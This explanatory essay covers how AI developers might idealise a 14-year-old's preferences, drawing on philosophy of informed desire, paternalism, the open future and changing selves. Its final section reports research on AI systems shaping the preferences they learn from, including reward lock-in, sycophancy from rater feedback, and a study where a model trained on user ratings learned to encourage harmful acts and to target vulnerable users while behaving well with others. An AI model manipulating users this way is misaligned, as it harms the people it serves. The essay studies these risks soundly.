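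Suppose the girl picks reply B because her friend ignored her at lunch. A developer could imagine several corrections.

| Correction | What changes | Her possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | She learns that her friend had just heard her parents were separating | A |
| Reasoning | She realises that she wants the friendship back, and that an angry message is a poor way to get it | A |
| Maturity | She no longer cares much whether a friend sits with her at lunch | A |

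All three corrections lead to A, but for different reasons. After either of the first two, she still wants a loyal friend and is hurt when she seems to have lost one. Somebody could explain either one to her tonight, and she could say, "If I'd known that, I would have picked A." The third correction removes the concern that made her ask for help. Most people may care less about lunch tables at 30, but caring about them at 14 isn't an error of fact or logic.

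The line is less clear for self-control, because she may wish she were calmer, so calming her down would serve one of her own aims. It is also unclear for experience. How it feels to lose a close friend for a year is a relevant fact, but she may not fully grasp it without living through something similar, which could change what she values.

### Objections to the ideal adviser

Brandt's method depends on vivid information, but David Velleman pointed out in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that the same facts can affect people differently depending on how someone represents them. The girl might hear that her message could be on thirty phones by breakfast, or that her class might see it. Neither is obviously the ideal description of the risk. A developer could try several versions and rely only on choices that stay the same. Sometimes no choice would, which is a problem for a theory that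 needs a definite answer, but a developer can then leave the matter to the girl.

David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that to compare a life with this friend to a life with other friends, an adviser would need to know what it is like to live each one. But if she lived them one after another, the first would affect how she experienced the second. Some lives also depend on not knowing the alternatives. Sobel's example is an Amish person who has had little contact with the wider world. Someone who remembers many other lives couldn't reproduce that person's experience. If the adviser's memory of each life were erased before the next, and all the memories were then restored at once, she might be too overwhelmed to compare anything.

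Choosing between two messages may take only a few more facts, not knowledge of what every possible life would be like. But those facts can also move the girl away from what she would choose with full information. The news about the parents' separation might move her from B to A, and then learning that her friend has been mocking her in a group chat for weeks might move her back to B. A developer can reasonably concentrate on the facts most likely to matter, but it should describe the result as a better-informed choice, not as her true preference.

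Even if a fully informed adviser could exist, she might no longer care about the right things. Sobel suggests that she might regard her ordinary self much as we would regard ourselves after a serious brain injury, and doubt whether such a life was worth living. Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that so much information could change someone's personality and concerns so deeply that her verdict would lose authority over the person she used to be. The worry is especially strong for a 14-year-old, whose concerns a fully informed adult might find tedious.

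A defender could stipulate that the adviser cares about the girl. But caring could mean helping her get what she now wants or protecting what is good for her, and the theory was supposed to explain how those are connected. Rosati's later work offers a better repair, which is to use only conditions that the actual person would accept as giving the answer authority. A developer could ask an adolescent whether she would trust the opinion she would have after a night's sleep, the one she would have if she knew why her friend had been silent, and the one she would have at 30. If she accepted the first two and rejected the third, she herself would have distinguished being better informed from being more mature.

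David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) challenges the reason for correcting desires. Good light helps someone read a clock because the time the clock shows doesn't depend on the light. But if something is good for the girl only because she would want it if informed, there is no independent fact for the information to help her see. Correcting her desires then looks like a way to avoid embarrassing results, such as the conclusion that milk is good for Lonnie.

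The best answer is that people want things because of what they believe about them. The girl wants to hurt someone who deliberately snubbed her, and if there was no snub, sending the message won't do that. This justifies correcting her factual mistakes, but not replacing her concern with an older person's.

A developer can treat informed desires as evidence of the girl's interests, or use them to respect her aims, without believing that they determine what is good. If it wants evidence, it can imagine her as more mature wherever this makes the estimate more accurate, but it must also listen to clinicians and look at what happens to girls who receive each reply. If it wants to respect her aims, it should make only the corrections she would accept. Problems arise when a developer makes corrections she would not accept, as the first approach allows, and then claims to have done what she wanted.

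### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies idealisation to humankind as a whole. It describes a future superintelligent AI whose goal would be to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to their own ideals and "had grown up farther together", and to act where those wishes agreed.

The phrase about growing up refers mainly to people developing together. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to model how people influence one another, since someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would develop strangely. The phrase also covers individual maturing, because the essay imagines checking a person's opinion after fifty more years of growing up.

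In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B is a small extrapolation. Yudkowsky measures such steps by "distance", or how hard it would be to explain the result to the person's present self. Fred would readily agree to a short-distance result, would need long education and argument to accept a medium-distance one, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. For the girl, the news about the friend's parents is a short step, and indifference to lunch tables is probably a medium one.

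Two other measures are "spread", which is how unpredictable the extrapolation is, and "muddle", which is how far the person's wishes contradict one another. As distance, spread or muddle increases, the case for acting weakens, and the case for steering people towards something weakens faster than the case for stopping something they would regret. On this principle, an uncertain guess about what the girl will value could justify a chatbot suggesting that she wait before sending the message, but not steering her towards different friends.

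These rules would treat adolescents differently than a pooled reward model would. Yudkowsky says that a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. A small group that felt strongly could therefore block a policy instead of being averaged out. However, adolescents whose own values conflict would lose some of that influence because their preferences are muddled.

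The essay says little about children, and what it says points in different directions.

- In everyday life, a helper shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept. Parents and children are among the exceptions that society recognises.
- Extrapolating an infant's wishes in isolation might not produce a human adult, because the idea that infants should grow into people belongs to their parents and not to the infants.
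- Humanity might decide that a 6-year-old must grow into an 18-year-old before choosing what to become. Yudkowsky offers this as a possibility, not as a rule for the AI.

Adolescents are not mentioned. In a later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky explains why very young children should be included although they have no power: they will live in the resulting future, ignoring them would be unfair, and their relatives might object. The same page lists three main ways to extrapolate a person's wishes, and growing older is not among them. The three are more knowledge, fuller consideration of arguments, and greater self-knowledge with some added self-control. Yudkowsky also notes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

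Yudkowsky did not propose this for chatbots, and the later account describes it as too difficult even for a first attempt at superintelligence. Today's developers are closer to the human helper in the essay, who guesses unreliably and is too easily tempted to interfere for someone's own good. That gives them a reason to stay at short distances from what a young person currently wants. The later account's advice on people with circular preferences among pizza toppings may be more useful to them. One option is to let such people choose their own toppings and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. For adolescents, that could mean a free choice of conversational style alongside firm limits on help with self-harm.

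### Looking behind the preference

All these methods start from a preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is often the wrong place to start, because people construct preferences from their reasons and values. The paper also points out that it is unclear what aligning an AI system with someone means once her preferences change.

One difficulty they discuss affects any attempt to correct a choice. To remove the girl's mistakes, a developer has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and her choices alone can't show this. A common model of imperfect choice is the Bradley–Terry formula with one addition, *β*, for how reliably she picks what she values:

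$$P(B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta(U_B-U_A))}$$

Here *U* is how much she values each reply. If she values B one point more and *β* is 1, she picks B 73% of the time. She also picks B 73% of the time if she values A one point more and *β* is −1, which means she tends to choose against her own values. The second explanation is absurd, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that even preferring simpler models can't rule out such explanations. The same problem arises with more plausible explanations. She may want revenge and be pursuing it sensibly, or she may want her friend back and be going about it badly.

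Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A model that assumes this gives more weight to choices that follow longer thought, to estimate what people would do if they were more reflective and informed. If the girl picks B in ten seconds and A after an hour, the model would give more weight to A. That seems a good default, though she could also spend the hour getting angrier.

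They also propose modelling a decision in three steps. The person evaluates the options by several values, weighs those values against one another where she can, and then decides. The girl may think B shows more self-respect and A more kindness, and have no settled view of which matters more here. Asking about each value separately would reveal this, which a forced choice would hide. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) discusses similar "thick" models of value for institutions as well as AI.

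Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend aligning AI systems with standards suited to a social role, such as that of a good assistant, and having all the relevant stakeholders negotiate those standards. A developer would then ask adolescents what a good assistant should do for an angry 14-year-old, as well as which reply they like. The developer would not have to predict the girl's ideal self, but adolescents' participation would matter more, because if only adults negotiate the standard, they will decide what counts as good assistance for someone whose reasons they may not know.

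### Trying it with real people

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tested a partial form of idealisation in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). A language model interviewed 500 Americans about how a chatbot should answer divisive questions, such as a request for advice about abortion, and drew out the values behind their answers. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a map of which values people considered wiser in which situations. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well.

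This method uses real people's judgements about moral growth instead of a hypothetical adviser's. But feeling represented by the map doesn't show that it is right, and asking which value is "wiser" raises the problem of maturity again. Adults judging the girl's quarrel might call it wiser to value calm over loyalty only because they had come to value calm themselves. A developer would need to collect adolescents' judgements separately and compare them with adults'.

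A developer could also make the short corrections with adolescents. It could show them a scripted quarrel and the two replies, record their first choice, and ask what they would want to know before deciding. It could then give them those facts in more than one wording, ask again the next day, and record their reasons. This would measure how often information changes their choices, without anyone having to guess how greater maturity would change them.

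In a real conversation, the chatbot usually won't know why the friend went quiet. It can ask whether the girl knows, suggest that there may be an explanation, and help her find out. If she learns the facts, sleeps on them and still wants reply B, a developer may sometimes have good reason to withhold it. But the developer would then be overriding her informed preference to protect her interests, and shouldn't describe reply A as what she really wanted.

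## Judging by the adult the young person will become

At 25, the girl may be grateful that a chatbot talked her out of sending an angry message to her friend. Parents often count on this sort of gratitude when they insist on piano practice or an early night. A developer could similarly try to predict what she will think of the chatbot's advice once she has grown up, instead of working out what she would want tonight if she knew more.

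### A wager on later approval

The best-known form of this idea comes from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972). Paternalism is, roughly, interfering with someone's liberty for their own good. Dworkin argues that parents may do this because children lack some of the abilities needed for fully rational decisions, such as putting off a reward, and because some of the dangers they face could do permanent harm. He limits this power by treating each restriction as a parent's "wager" that the child will later see it was wise. He calls this standard future-oriented consent because it depends on what the child will come to welcome.

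Dworkin offered later approval as a limit on parents' power, not as a complete justification for using it. Rosemary Carter went further in 1977, defending at length the idea that later approval can justify an act. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, also argues that consent given after an act can make it permissible, just as prior consent can.

The 25-year-old is a different judge from the ideal adviser, who is the girl herself with her ignorance removed. Nobody can check what the ideal adviser would say, because she never exists, but a researcher will probably be able to ask the 25-year-old. She won't be ideal, though, and may have forgotten the quarrel or picked up prejudices she didn't have at 14. If her parents taught her that women shouldn't be doctors, she may be glad at 25 that they steered her away from medicine, while a better-informed version of her would object.

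A parent who relies on future-oriented consent is also more candid, because the parent admits to overruling the child and hopes the child will come to accept it. Some philosophers have claimed that if we make people do what they would choose if fully rational, we aren't really opposing their will. Dworkin sees nothing to gain from disguising interference in this way.

A person can be glad that something was done to her without consenting to it. Chwang gives the example of a prankster who throws your bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it. You can be glad he did it and still demand that he pay for the bag. On Chwang's account, consenting means not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. The girl could be glad at 25 that she kept her friend and still resent the way a chatbot pushed her. A developer that asked only whether she was happy with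 how things turned out would then wrongly count her as consenting.

Later approval doesn't seem necessary for an interference to be right. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* considers someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If we pull him back and he condemns us for it, we should leave him alone from then on, but we were still right to stop him as long as we didn't know he would object.

People can also die before they give their verdict. Chwang replies that we can judge an act by the verdict the person acting could reasonably expect. Chwang adds that prior consent has similar problems, since a surgeon may be deceived about what a patient agreed to. This deals with unexpected deaths, but the proposal gives no guidance on how to treat a terminally ill 14-year-old, because nobody can reasonably expect an adult verdict from her.

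The girl could also approve at 25 and regret it at 40. Chwang points out that people waver before an event too, but a developer would still have to pick an age. No age is the obvious choice, because adults' values keep shifting until about 40.

### How upbringing produces the approval

A harder problem is that the people who make choices for a child also help to form the adult who later judges those choices. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court sided with Amish parents who had taken their children out of school after eighth grade, at about 13 or 14, although state law required them to attend until 16. A boy who leaves school at 14 and learns to farm might be content at 30 and thank his parents. If he had stayed at school and become an engineer, he might have thanked the state just as sincerely. Each upbringing produces a man who approves of it, so we can't use either man's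 approval to judge which upbringing was better for the boy.

Chwang accepts that nearly all parents instil the values by which their children later judge them. Some of these children never had a contrary opinion, so they had no chance to object. For Chwang, whether a child's later approval counts depends on what caused it. Approval produced by brainwashing doesn't count because brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning, whereas a pedestrian whom we hold back from a bridge can still think for himself about whether we were right. Chwang leaves open which causes are legitimate, and ordinary upbringing lies between these two cases.

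A case in Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) suggests that the adult's approval isn't enough to justify how her views were formed, even if she knows everything about how she came to hold them. A government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a man adopt a child, although he is firmly opposed to it. He comes to love the child so much that he is still glad when he learns what the government did, yet the methods still seem wrong. We therefore have to judge the methods separately, including those of a chatbot that helps to form the tastes by which its user later judges it.

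### The right to an open future

Joel Feinberg's essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) suggests protecting the adult's ability to choose, so that nobody has to guess what she will approve of. Millum's *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014) sets out the argument. Adults have rights that young children can't yet use, such as the right to choose a religion. Feinberg holds that others must keep these rights in trust for the child, because people can violate them in advance. A two-month-old baby can't walk down the street, but someone who cut off her legs would violate her future right to do so.

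*Re-defining an Open Future* (Murdoch, 2014) recounts how Feinberg applied this to the Amish case. The court worried that the state would largely determine the children's religious future if it required two more years of school. Feinberg thought this missed the point, which was to give the children the best opportunity to determine that future themselves. He did not go so far as to say that the court had decided the case wrongly.

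Feinberg saw that his own proposal seems circular. To determine her own life, a child needs a self capable of doing so, but she can't have made that self without already having one. Her good raises the same difficulty. If it consists in fulfilling her own interests and talents, her parents can't simply aim at it when they decide which interests to encourage, because their decision partly determines what her good will be.

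His answer is that selves form gradually. A baby already has tendencies from heredity and her early surroundings, and good parents respond to them. She gains more say in what happens next as she grows up. Her character is never wholly unformed, and it doesn't have to be complete before she can contribute to it. In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard defends a related answer to the question of how people can create themselves by acquiring new values. She argues that a person can be guided by a value she is still trying to acquire. For example, a girl who is working at becoming a more patient friend can be guided by a patience she doesn't yet have.

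Feinberg's answer makes the circle less troubling at 14 than in infancy. By then a young person has recognisable values and fairly settled traits, and she has spent years choosing friends and pastimes. If she later approves of a choice that built on these, her approval is partly the result of her own influence as well as her parents'. But the answer leaves open how much she must have contributed. It also isn't always good for a child to follow her early tendencies. Millum points out that a lazy child benefits from exercise and a shy one from practising her social skills.

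Other critics doubt that a child's future can be kept open. William Galston objects that families inevitably shape children in specific ways, and Claudia Mills questions whether an open future is possible or desirable. Murdoch replies that Feinberg never asked parents to be neutral and expected them to pass on their values, as long as the child could still choose her own way of life as an adult.

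This reply answers Galston, but it doesn't settle how many options parents must preserve. Millum imagines a sect that admits only people who were baptised as babies. A father who declines a free baptism for his daughter ensures that she can never join. A mother who moves for work may put her son in a decent school that has no music lessons. Neither parent seems to have violated a child's rights, so the right can't require parents to preserve as many options as possible. It is more plausible that children are entitled to a reasonable range, but then we need another argument to establish which options belong in it, and Millum concludes that the right itself adds nothing to that argument.

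Millum also finds a gap in the argument from adults' rights to children's. If someone lends you his pen today, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday or would refuse tomorrow. Respecting autonomy means respecting what people decide now, and a small child has no such decisions to respect. The example also counts against future-oriented consent, since the owner's agreement tomorrow wouldn't give you permission to take the pen today. Chwang would disagree, at least where we have good reason to expect that the owner won't mind. But by 14 the girl can make some decisions for herself, and Millum thinks an older child's present preferences deserve some respect for that reason.

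Millum argues that a right to an open future derived from adult autonomy doesn't determine which preferences others may encourage in a child. We may persuade an adult to dislike whisky by explaining its link to cancer, so influencing a child in the same way can't violate the child's future rights. The right therefore can't help a developer decide which values its chatbot should encourage, although brainwashing would still be wrong because it damages a child's ability to think.

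The idea is more useful when one option is much harder to undo than the other. If the girl waits, she can still send her message tomorrow, but she can't take it back once she sends it. That is a reason for reply A, whatever she turns out to think at 25. Dworkin likewise suggests that rational people would accept a waiting period before decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and irreversible, particularly when they are too upset to think clearly. A quarrel is much less serious than the suicide Dworkin had in mind, so it might justify suggesting that she wait but hardly refusing to help. Dworkin also wants whoever interferes to prove the harm and use the least restrictive means available.

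### When the choice changes the values

Some choices change the values a person will later use to judge them. L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it changes core parts of who someone is, including her values. Pettigrew's examples are becoming a parent, moving to a new country and learning that one has a terminal illness. A chatbot's advice about one quarrel is unlikely to have this effect, but changing schools at 14 might. Growing up also changes people's values, even though no one chooses to grow up.

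Dworkin's wager has a modern version in economists' work on "nudges", which are ways of presenting options that make people more likely to pick one of them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people nudged would judge themselves better off afterwards. Paul and Sunstein later saw that a nudge can pass this test by changing people's values. If a government nudges a woman who prefers to be childless into adopting, she may approve only because she has since fallen in love with the child.

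A nudge can leave someone worse off even if she approves of it both beforehand and afterwards. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives the example of someone who scores parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120, and will keep those scores if she remains childless. If she adopts, her outlook darkens and she scores parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. She prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so a nudge towards adoption passes both tests. Yet she ends up with a life she scores at 12 when she could have had one she would score at 120. Approval depends only on which option she ranks higher, so it doesn't detect the fall in her scores.

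Pettigrew's alternative treats a person as a series of selves, with the present self choosing on behalf of all of them. She should give each self a weight, multiply each self's score for an option by that weight, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. If the would-be parent gives her present self three-quarters of the weight, adopting gets 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99, which is less than the 120 for staying childless.

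Suppose the 14-year-old is offered a place at a music school in another city and asks a chatbot whether to take it. The scores below are invented.

| | Her score now | Score from the adult this path produces | Score from the adult the other path produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Leaving | 3 | 8 | 4 |

If she stays, the resulting adult will prefer staying, by 7 to 4. If she leaves, the resulting adult will prefer leaving, by 8 to 5. Both approve of their own path, so approval can't decide between them. Now let *w* be the weight on her present self, which leaves 1 − *w* for the adult:

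$$\text{Staying} = 8w + 7(1-w) = 7 + w$$

$$\text{Leaving} = 3w + 8(1-w) = 8 - 5w$$

Staying wins if 7 + *w* is greater than 8 − 5*w*, which happens when *w* is more than 1/6.

| Weight on her present self | Staying | Leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 8.00 |
| 1/16 | 7.06 | 7.69 |
| 1/6 | 7.17 | 7.17 |
| 1/2 | 7.50 | 5.50 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 3.00 |

Giving the girl's present self a weight of 1 amounts to direct elicitation, and a weight of 0 leaves the decision to the adult she will become. Weighting every year of her life equally sounds fair. If she has four years left before adulthood and sixty after it, her present self then gets a weight of 1/16, and the result is that she should leave. If the girl and the adult each get half the weight, the result is that she should stay.

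The calculation ignores the last column of the first table. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, justifies this by arguing that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to what you ought to do for your own sake. His example is a woman who will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she doesn't. A test of later approval would reject both of her options, just as it accepts both of the girl's.

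The scores also have to mean the same thing to each self. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes a woman, Cheragh, who knows that writing a novel will raise her literary standards so much that she will be disappointed with the result. Music school could do something similar. If it made the girl a harsher judge, so that she scored the same life at 7 instead of 8, staying would win as long as her present self had any weight. A one-point change in how she uses the scale can therefore matter as much as the choice of weights.

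### Which self has authority

Nobody has a formula for setting the weights. Pettigrew finds that reason alone imposes few rules, and the firmest considerations are moral. We should give some weight to every self whose values we don't find abhorrent, and we may owe more to a self that our decision affects especially strongly. If the girl takes up smoking and is ill at 50, her 50-year-old self has a strong claim to be considered. *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves* (Viganò, 2023) likewise treats prudence as a matter of moral requirements concerning both present and future selves.

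Derek Parfit's work suggests weighting selves by how closely they are connected through shared memories, beliefs and values. Pettigrew retells Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. He fears he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document to transfer the land and makes his wife promise never to cancel it, even if he asks her to. Years later, he asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because the older man can't release her from a promise she made to someone who was in important ways a different person. If that is right, being older doesn't automatically give a self more authority.

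Weighting by connection also limits the problem that an upbringing can produce the adult who approves of it. Pettigrew describes someone who scores childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would score parenthood at 128 after adopting. Even if the later self gets only a quarter of the weight, adopting scores 38 and remaining childless scores 12. If the weight stayed fixed, a developer could justify nearly any interference by turning the girl into an adult who was enthusiastic enough about it. If the weight falls as values move further apart, the adult's enthusiasm counts for less the more the interference has changed her. The drawback is that a 14-year-old could also discount a wiser adult self simply because that adult seems strange to her.

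Parfit also describes how, when young, he wanted to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. After he lost the wish, he asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide partly by what one wanted ten years ago, but Pettigrew argues that past values can sometimes count. The girl's case is easier, because she still wants to stay near her friends when she asks the chatbot for advice. She will live through the next four years whatever she thinks of them as an adult.

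Someone has to set the weights, and most 14-year-olds have never thought about how much their future selves should count. Pettigrew would allow a government to nudge people who haven't set their weights only if it has strong evidence that, both before and after the nudge, they would set them in a way that favoured it. Otherwise a powerful body would be choosing people's ends for them. The same worry applies to a company with millions of young users. The company could show adolescents the two totals and ask how much the adult's opinion should count, although their answers might change too.

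### What adults can report about being 14

Evidence could improve the scores, though it can't settle the weights. The simplest way to gather it is to ask adults what they now think of the choices their parents, schools or chatbots made for them at 14. Two of the biases in their answers push towards approval. Chwang takes both from Peter Gardner, who noted that nostalgia removes unpleasant things from memory and that some adults dismiss the suffering of the young, including what they suffered themselves. A woman who remembers her strict school fondly may have forgotten crying every Sunday night, or may remember it but think it trivial.

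Chwang replies that people make the same mistakes when looking ahead, by imagining the future too hopefully or caring too little about pain to come. This is a fair defence of later consent in principle, but it doesn't make adults' recollections accurate. The adults in the 13-year study of partner preferences were poor judges of how they had changed.

Adaptation is harder to correct for than bad memory. If the girl leaves for music school and later scores it at 8, she may have discovered how much she loves music, or she may have lost touch with her friends and learned not to mind. Pettigrew contrasts reducing the oppression in the world with making peace with it, and we think less of someone who chooses the second. A high score can reflect either love of music or adaptation to a loss, so researchers should also ask her what she gave up and whether she still misses it.

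A better study would start before the choice. If a music school with too many suitable applicants allocated its places by lottery, researchers could ask all the applicants at 14 to score both paths and predict how they would feel later. They could then question those who got in and those who didn't at 16, 18 and 25. The lottery would make the two groups similar at the start, so a later difference in their average scores would probably come from the school, although it could still reflect a change in the standards they judged by. Comparing the adults' memories of adolescence with the answers they gave at the time would also show how much those memories had changed.

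A developer could run a smaller version. Before restricting a feature for 16-year-olds, it could predict how many of them will say at 19 that they didn't mind, then publish the result when they reach that age. It should ask about the restriction separately from how things turned out, and ask the same questions of people who never had the restriction.

Asking people on both paths is the best way to find out whether an upbringing has simply produced its own approval. Suppose adults whose parents stopped them from smoking at 14 are glad of it, and adults who smoked wish somebody had stopped them. Their agreement can't come from having been stopped, since only one group was. Researchers should still check that the people who were stopped rate their lives at least as highly as those who smoked do, because agreement isn't proof. Pettigrew's unhappy parent would also prefer parenthood on either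 path. Where the groups disagree, as the two adults in the music school example do, a developer shouldn't cite either group's approval as a reason to overrule a 14-year-old.

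## When the AI system shapes the preferences it learns from

A chatbot may shape the preferences of the user whose ratings train it, much as parents help form the adult who later judges them. Suppose the 14-year-old clicks thumbs-up whenever a reply takes her side. The developer trains the next version to earn more thumbs-ups, so it takes her side more often. After a few months she finds advice like reply A cold and rates it lower than she would have at the start. Those ratings then help train another version. The developer sees her satisfaction rise, but can't tell from the ratings whether the chatbot has become better at giving her what she already wanted or has changed what she wants.

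One girl's clicks hardly affect a model with millions of users, but the same change can happen to many users at once, or to one user whose chatbot adapts to her. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Glickman and Sharot that produced a similar loop in people's judgments. In those experiments, algorithms trained on slightly biased human data became biased, and people who then used them grew more biased over time. Accurate algorithms made people's judgments more accurate.

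The feedback loop probably matters more for adolescents, but this is largely inference. Their values do change, and Daniel and colleagues found that values tend to change most in young people whose values are incoherent. But that research wasn't about chatbots, and someone whose values shift easily might lose a chatbot's influence as quickly as she picked it up. A safer claim is that influence on adolescents is harder to detect. A 13-year-old will be different at 16 whatever she talks to, so a change a chatbot caused can be mistaken for growing up.

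### A model in which the person changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in mathematical form. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, in which a system takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. In the standard model the rule for giving rewards never changes. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, lets it change. It has five parts:

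- *S*, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, which include her preferences, beliefs and moods
- *A*, the actions open to the AI system
- *T*, the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the current ones and the system's action
- *R*<sub>θ</sub>, the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to each step

Since *T* covers the person as well as the world, the system's actions can change her. Each version of her can score any step, including those taken when she is in a different state. For example, a 13-year-old can have a view on how a chatbot should treat her at 16.

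Carroll and colleagues define an AI system as influencing a person if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states she will pass through, compared with a system that does nothing. By this definition, a chatbot influences a girl if it speeds up, delays or redirects her growing up, but the changes she would have gone through anyway don't count as influence.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

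| What the system does | Natural Bob's score | Converted Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Shows conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and there are three steps. If the system does nothing, he stays in that state and the total score is 30. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every step, the total depends on whose scores count.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
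|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Bob at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Real-time reward | Bob at each step | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final reward | Bob at the end | 30 | 300 |

Over *n* steps, the real-time total is 100*n* − 200 for conspiracy theories and 10*n* for doing nothing. To maximize this total, a system that plans one or two steps ahead should leave Bob alone, and one that plans three or more should convert him. Under final reward, converting him gives the higher total even with a single step, because the converted Bob evaluates every step.

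Initial reward gives the answer most people would want, but only because the developer asked Bob before his conversion. If the developer had asked him afterwards, the best policy would be to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to convert him again if he ever returned to his earlier views. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again later may not help, since a converted Bob will repeat that he wants to stay as he is.

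An AI system that optimizes for a person's initial preferences can also push the person away from those preferences. In Carroll and colleagues' version of Parfit's poet example, a young man wants to become a poet, and an AI assistant encourages him. He becomes one and hates the life, but the assistant keeps giving him the encouragement he once wanted.

Diana's case has the same four scores as Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she is energised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the scores can treat them differently, because their scores are identical. Even with more accurate scores, someone would still have to judge which changes are good for a person.

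### How ordinary training can reward influence

Developers rarely specify which version of a person a training method serves, but Carroll and colleagues roughly match several methods to these objectives. Training a recommender system on clicks resembles optimizing real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Building a reward model once and training against it for a long time comes close to optimizing initial reward. RLHF for chatbots is more like optimizing final reward, since raters judge a reply after reading it. This means a reply can score well by flattering or persuading the rater, which may be one source of sycophancy.

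Considering only people's immediate reactions doesn't solve the problem, because the system will then choose clickbait, which gets a click now but loses trust later. YouTube tried planning further ahead partly for this reason. But a system that plans further ahead can also discover slower strategies, such as building a habit. Even a system that picks one item at a time can learn these strategies if the developer scores it on how long people stay and retrains it repeatedly. Carroll and colleagues argue that, under simplified conditions, this process eventually produces the same policy as long-range planning.

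It also matters who gives the feedback. If outside annotators rate a conversation, training directly rewards the system for influencing them, not the user. Using only adult raters therefore has one advantage for adolescents, because the system gets no direct reward for changing them. If a developer started training on teenagers' own clicks, it would get feedback from them, but they would lose that protection.

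Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this feedback loop with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings generated by another model. In therapy-style conversations, users who wanted to do something harmful gave the chatbot higher ratings when it supported them. The chatbot's answers were almost all acceptable at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging violence and drug use.

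The researchers then made only some users exploitable and gave them backgrounds that hinted at gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

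Adolescents are also a minority of users whose writing often reveals who they are, so a model could in principle learn to treat them differently in the same way. Williams and colleagues did not test this. They used simulated users and a model that is now old, so their study shows what this kind of training can produce but provides little evidence of how often it happens with real teenagers.

### Three years with a companion chatbot

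Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. A hypothetical case, tidier than real development, can illustrate them. A 13-year-old uses a companion chatbot until she is 16. At 13, she wants it to joke with her and agree with her. Without the chatbot, she would have come to prefer friends who argue back. If it encourages her to confide in it every night, she will prefer it to her friends by 16 and rate it very highly.

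| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Likely result for her |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | It draws her in, if her later enthusiasm outweighs any early reluctance |
| Final reward | Hers at 16, applied to all three years | It aims for the most satisfied 16-year-old it can produce |
| Initial reward | Hers at 13, applied to all three years | At 16 she still gets the jokes and agreement she wanted at 13 |
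| Natural shifts reward | That of the girl she would have been at each age without it | It follows her ordinary development, including any bad turns |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but it may not alter how she develops | It can do very little, since three years of close conversation would probably change her |
| Myopic reward | Her reaction to the next reply | It agrees with her tonight and ignores the effect on next year |
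| Privileged reward | One version of her that the developer selects | It depends on the selection, such as her better-informed self |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could result | It acts only if none of them would rather it had done nothing |

Natural shifts reward is appealing for adolescents because it leaves room for growing up, but it depends on how a girl would have developed without the chatbot, which nobody can observe. It also gives no credit for helping her do better than she would have alone. If she would have become more isolated by 16 without the chatbot, the chatbot would treat that isolation as the standard.

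Privileged reward covers proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition, and it brings back the question of which self has authority.

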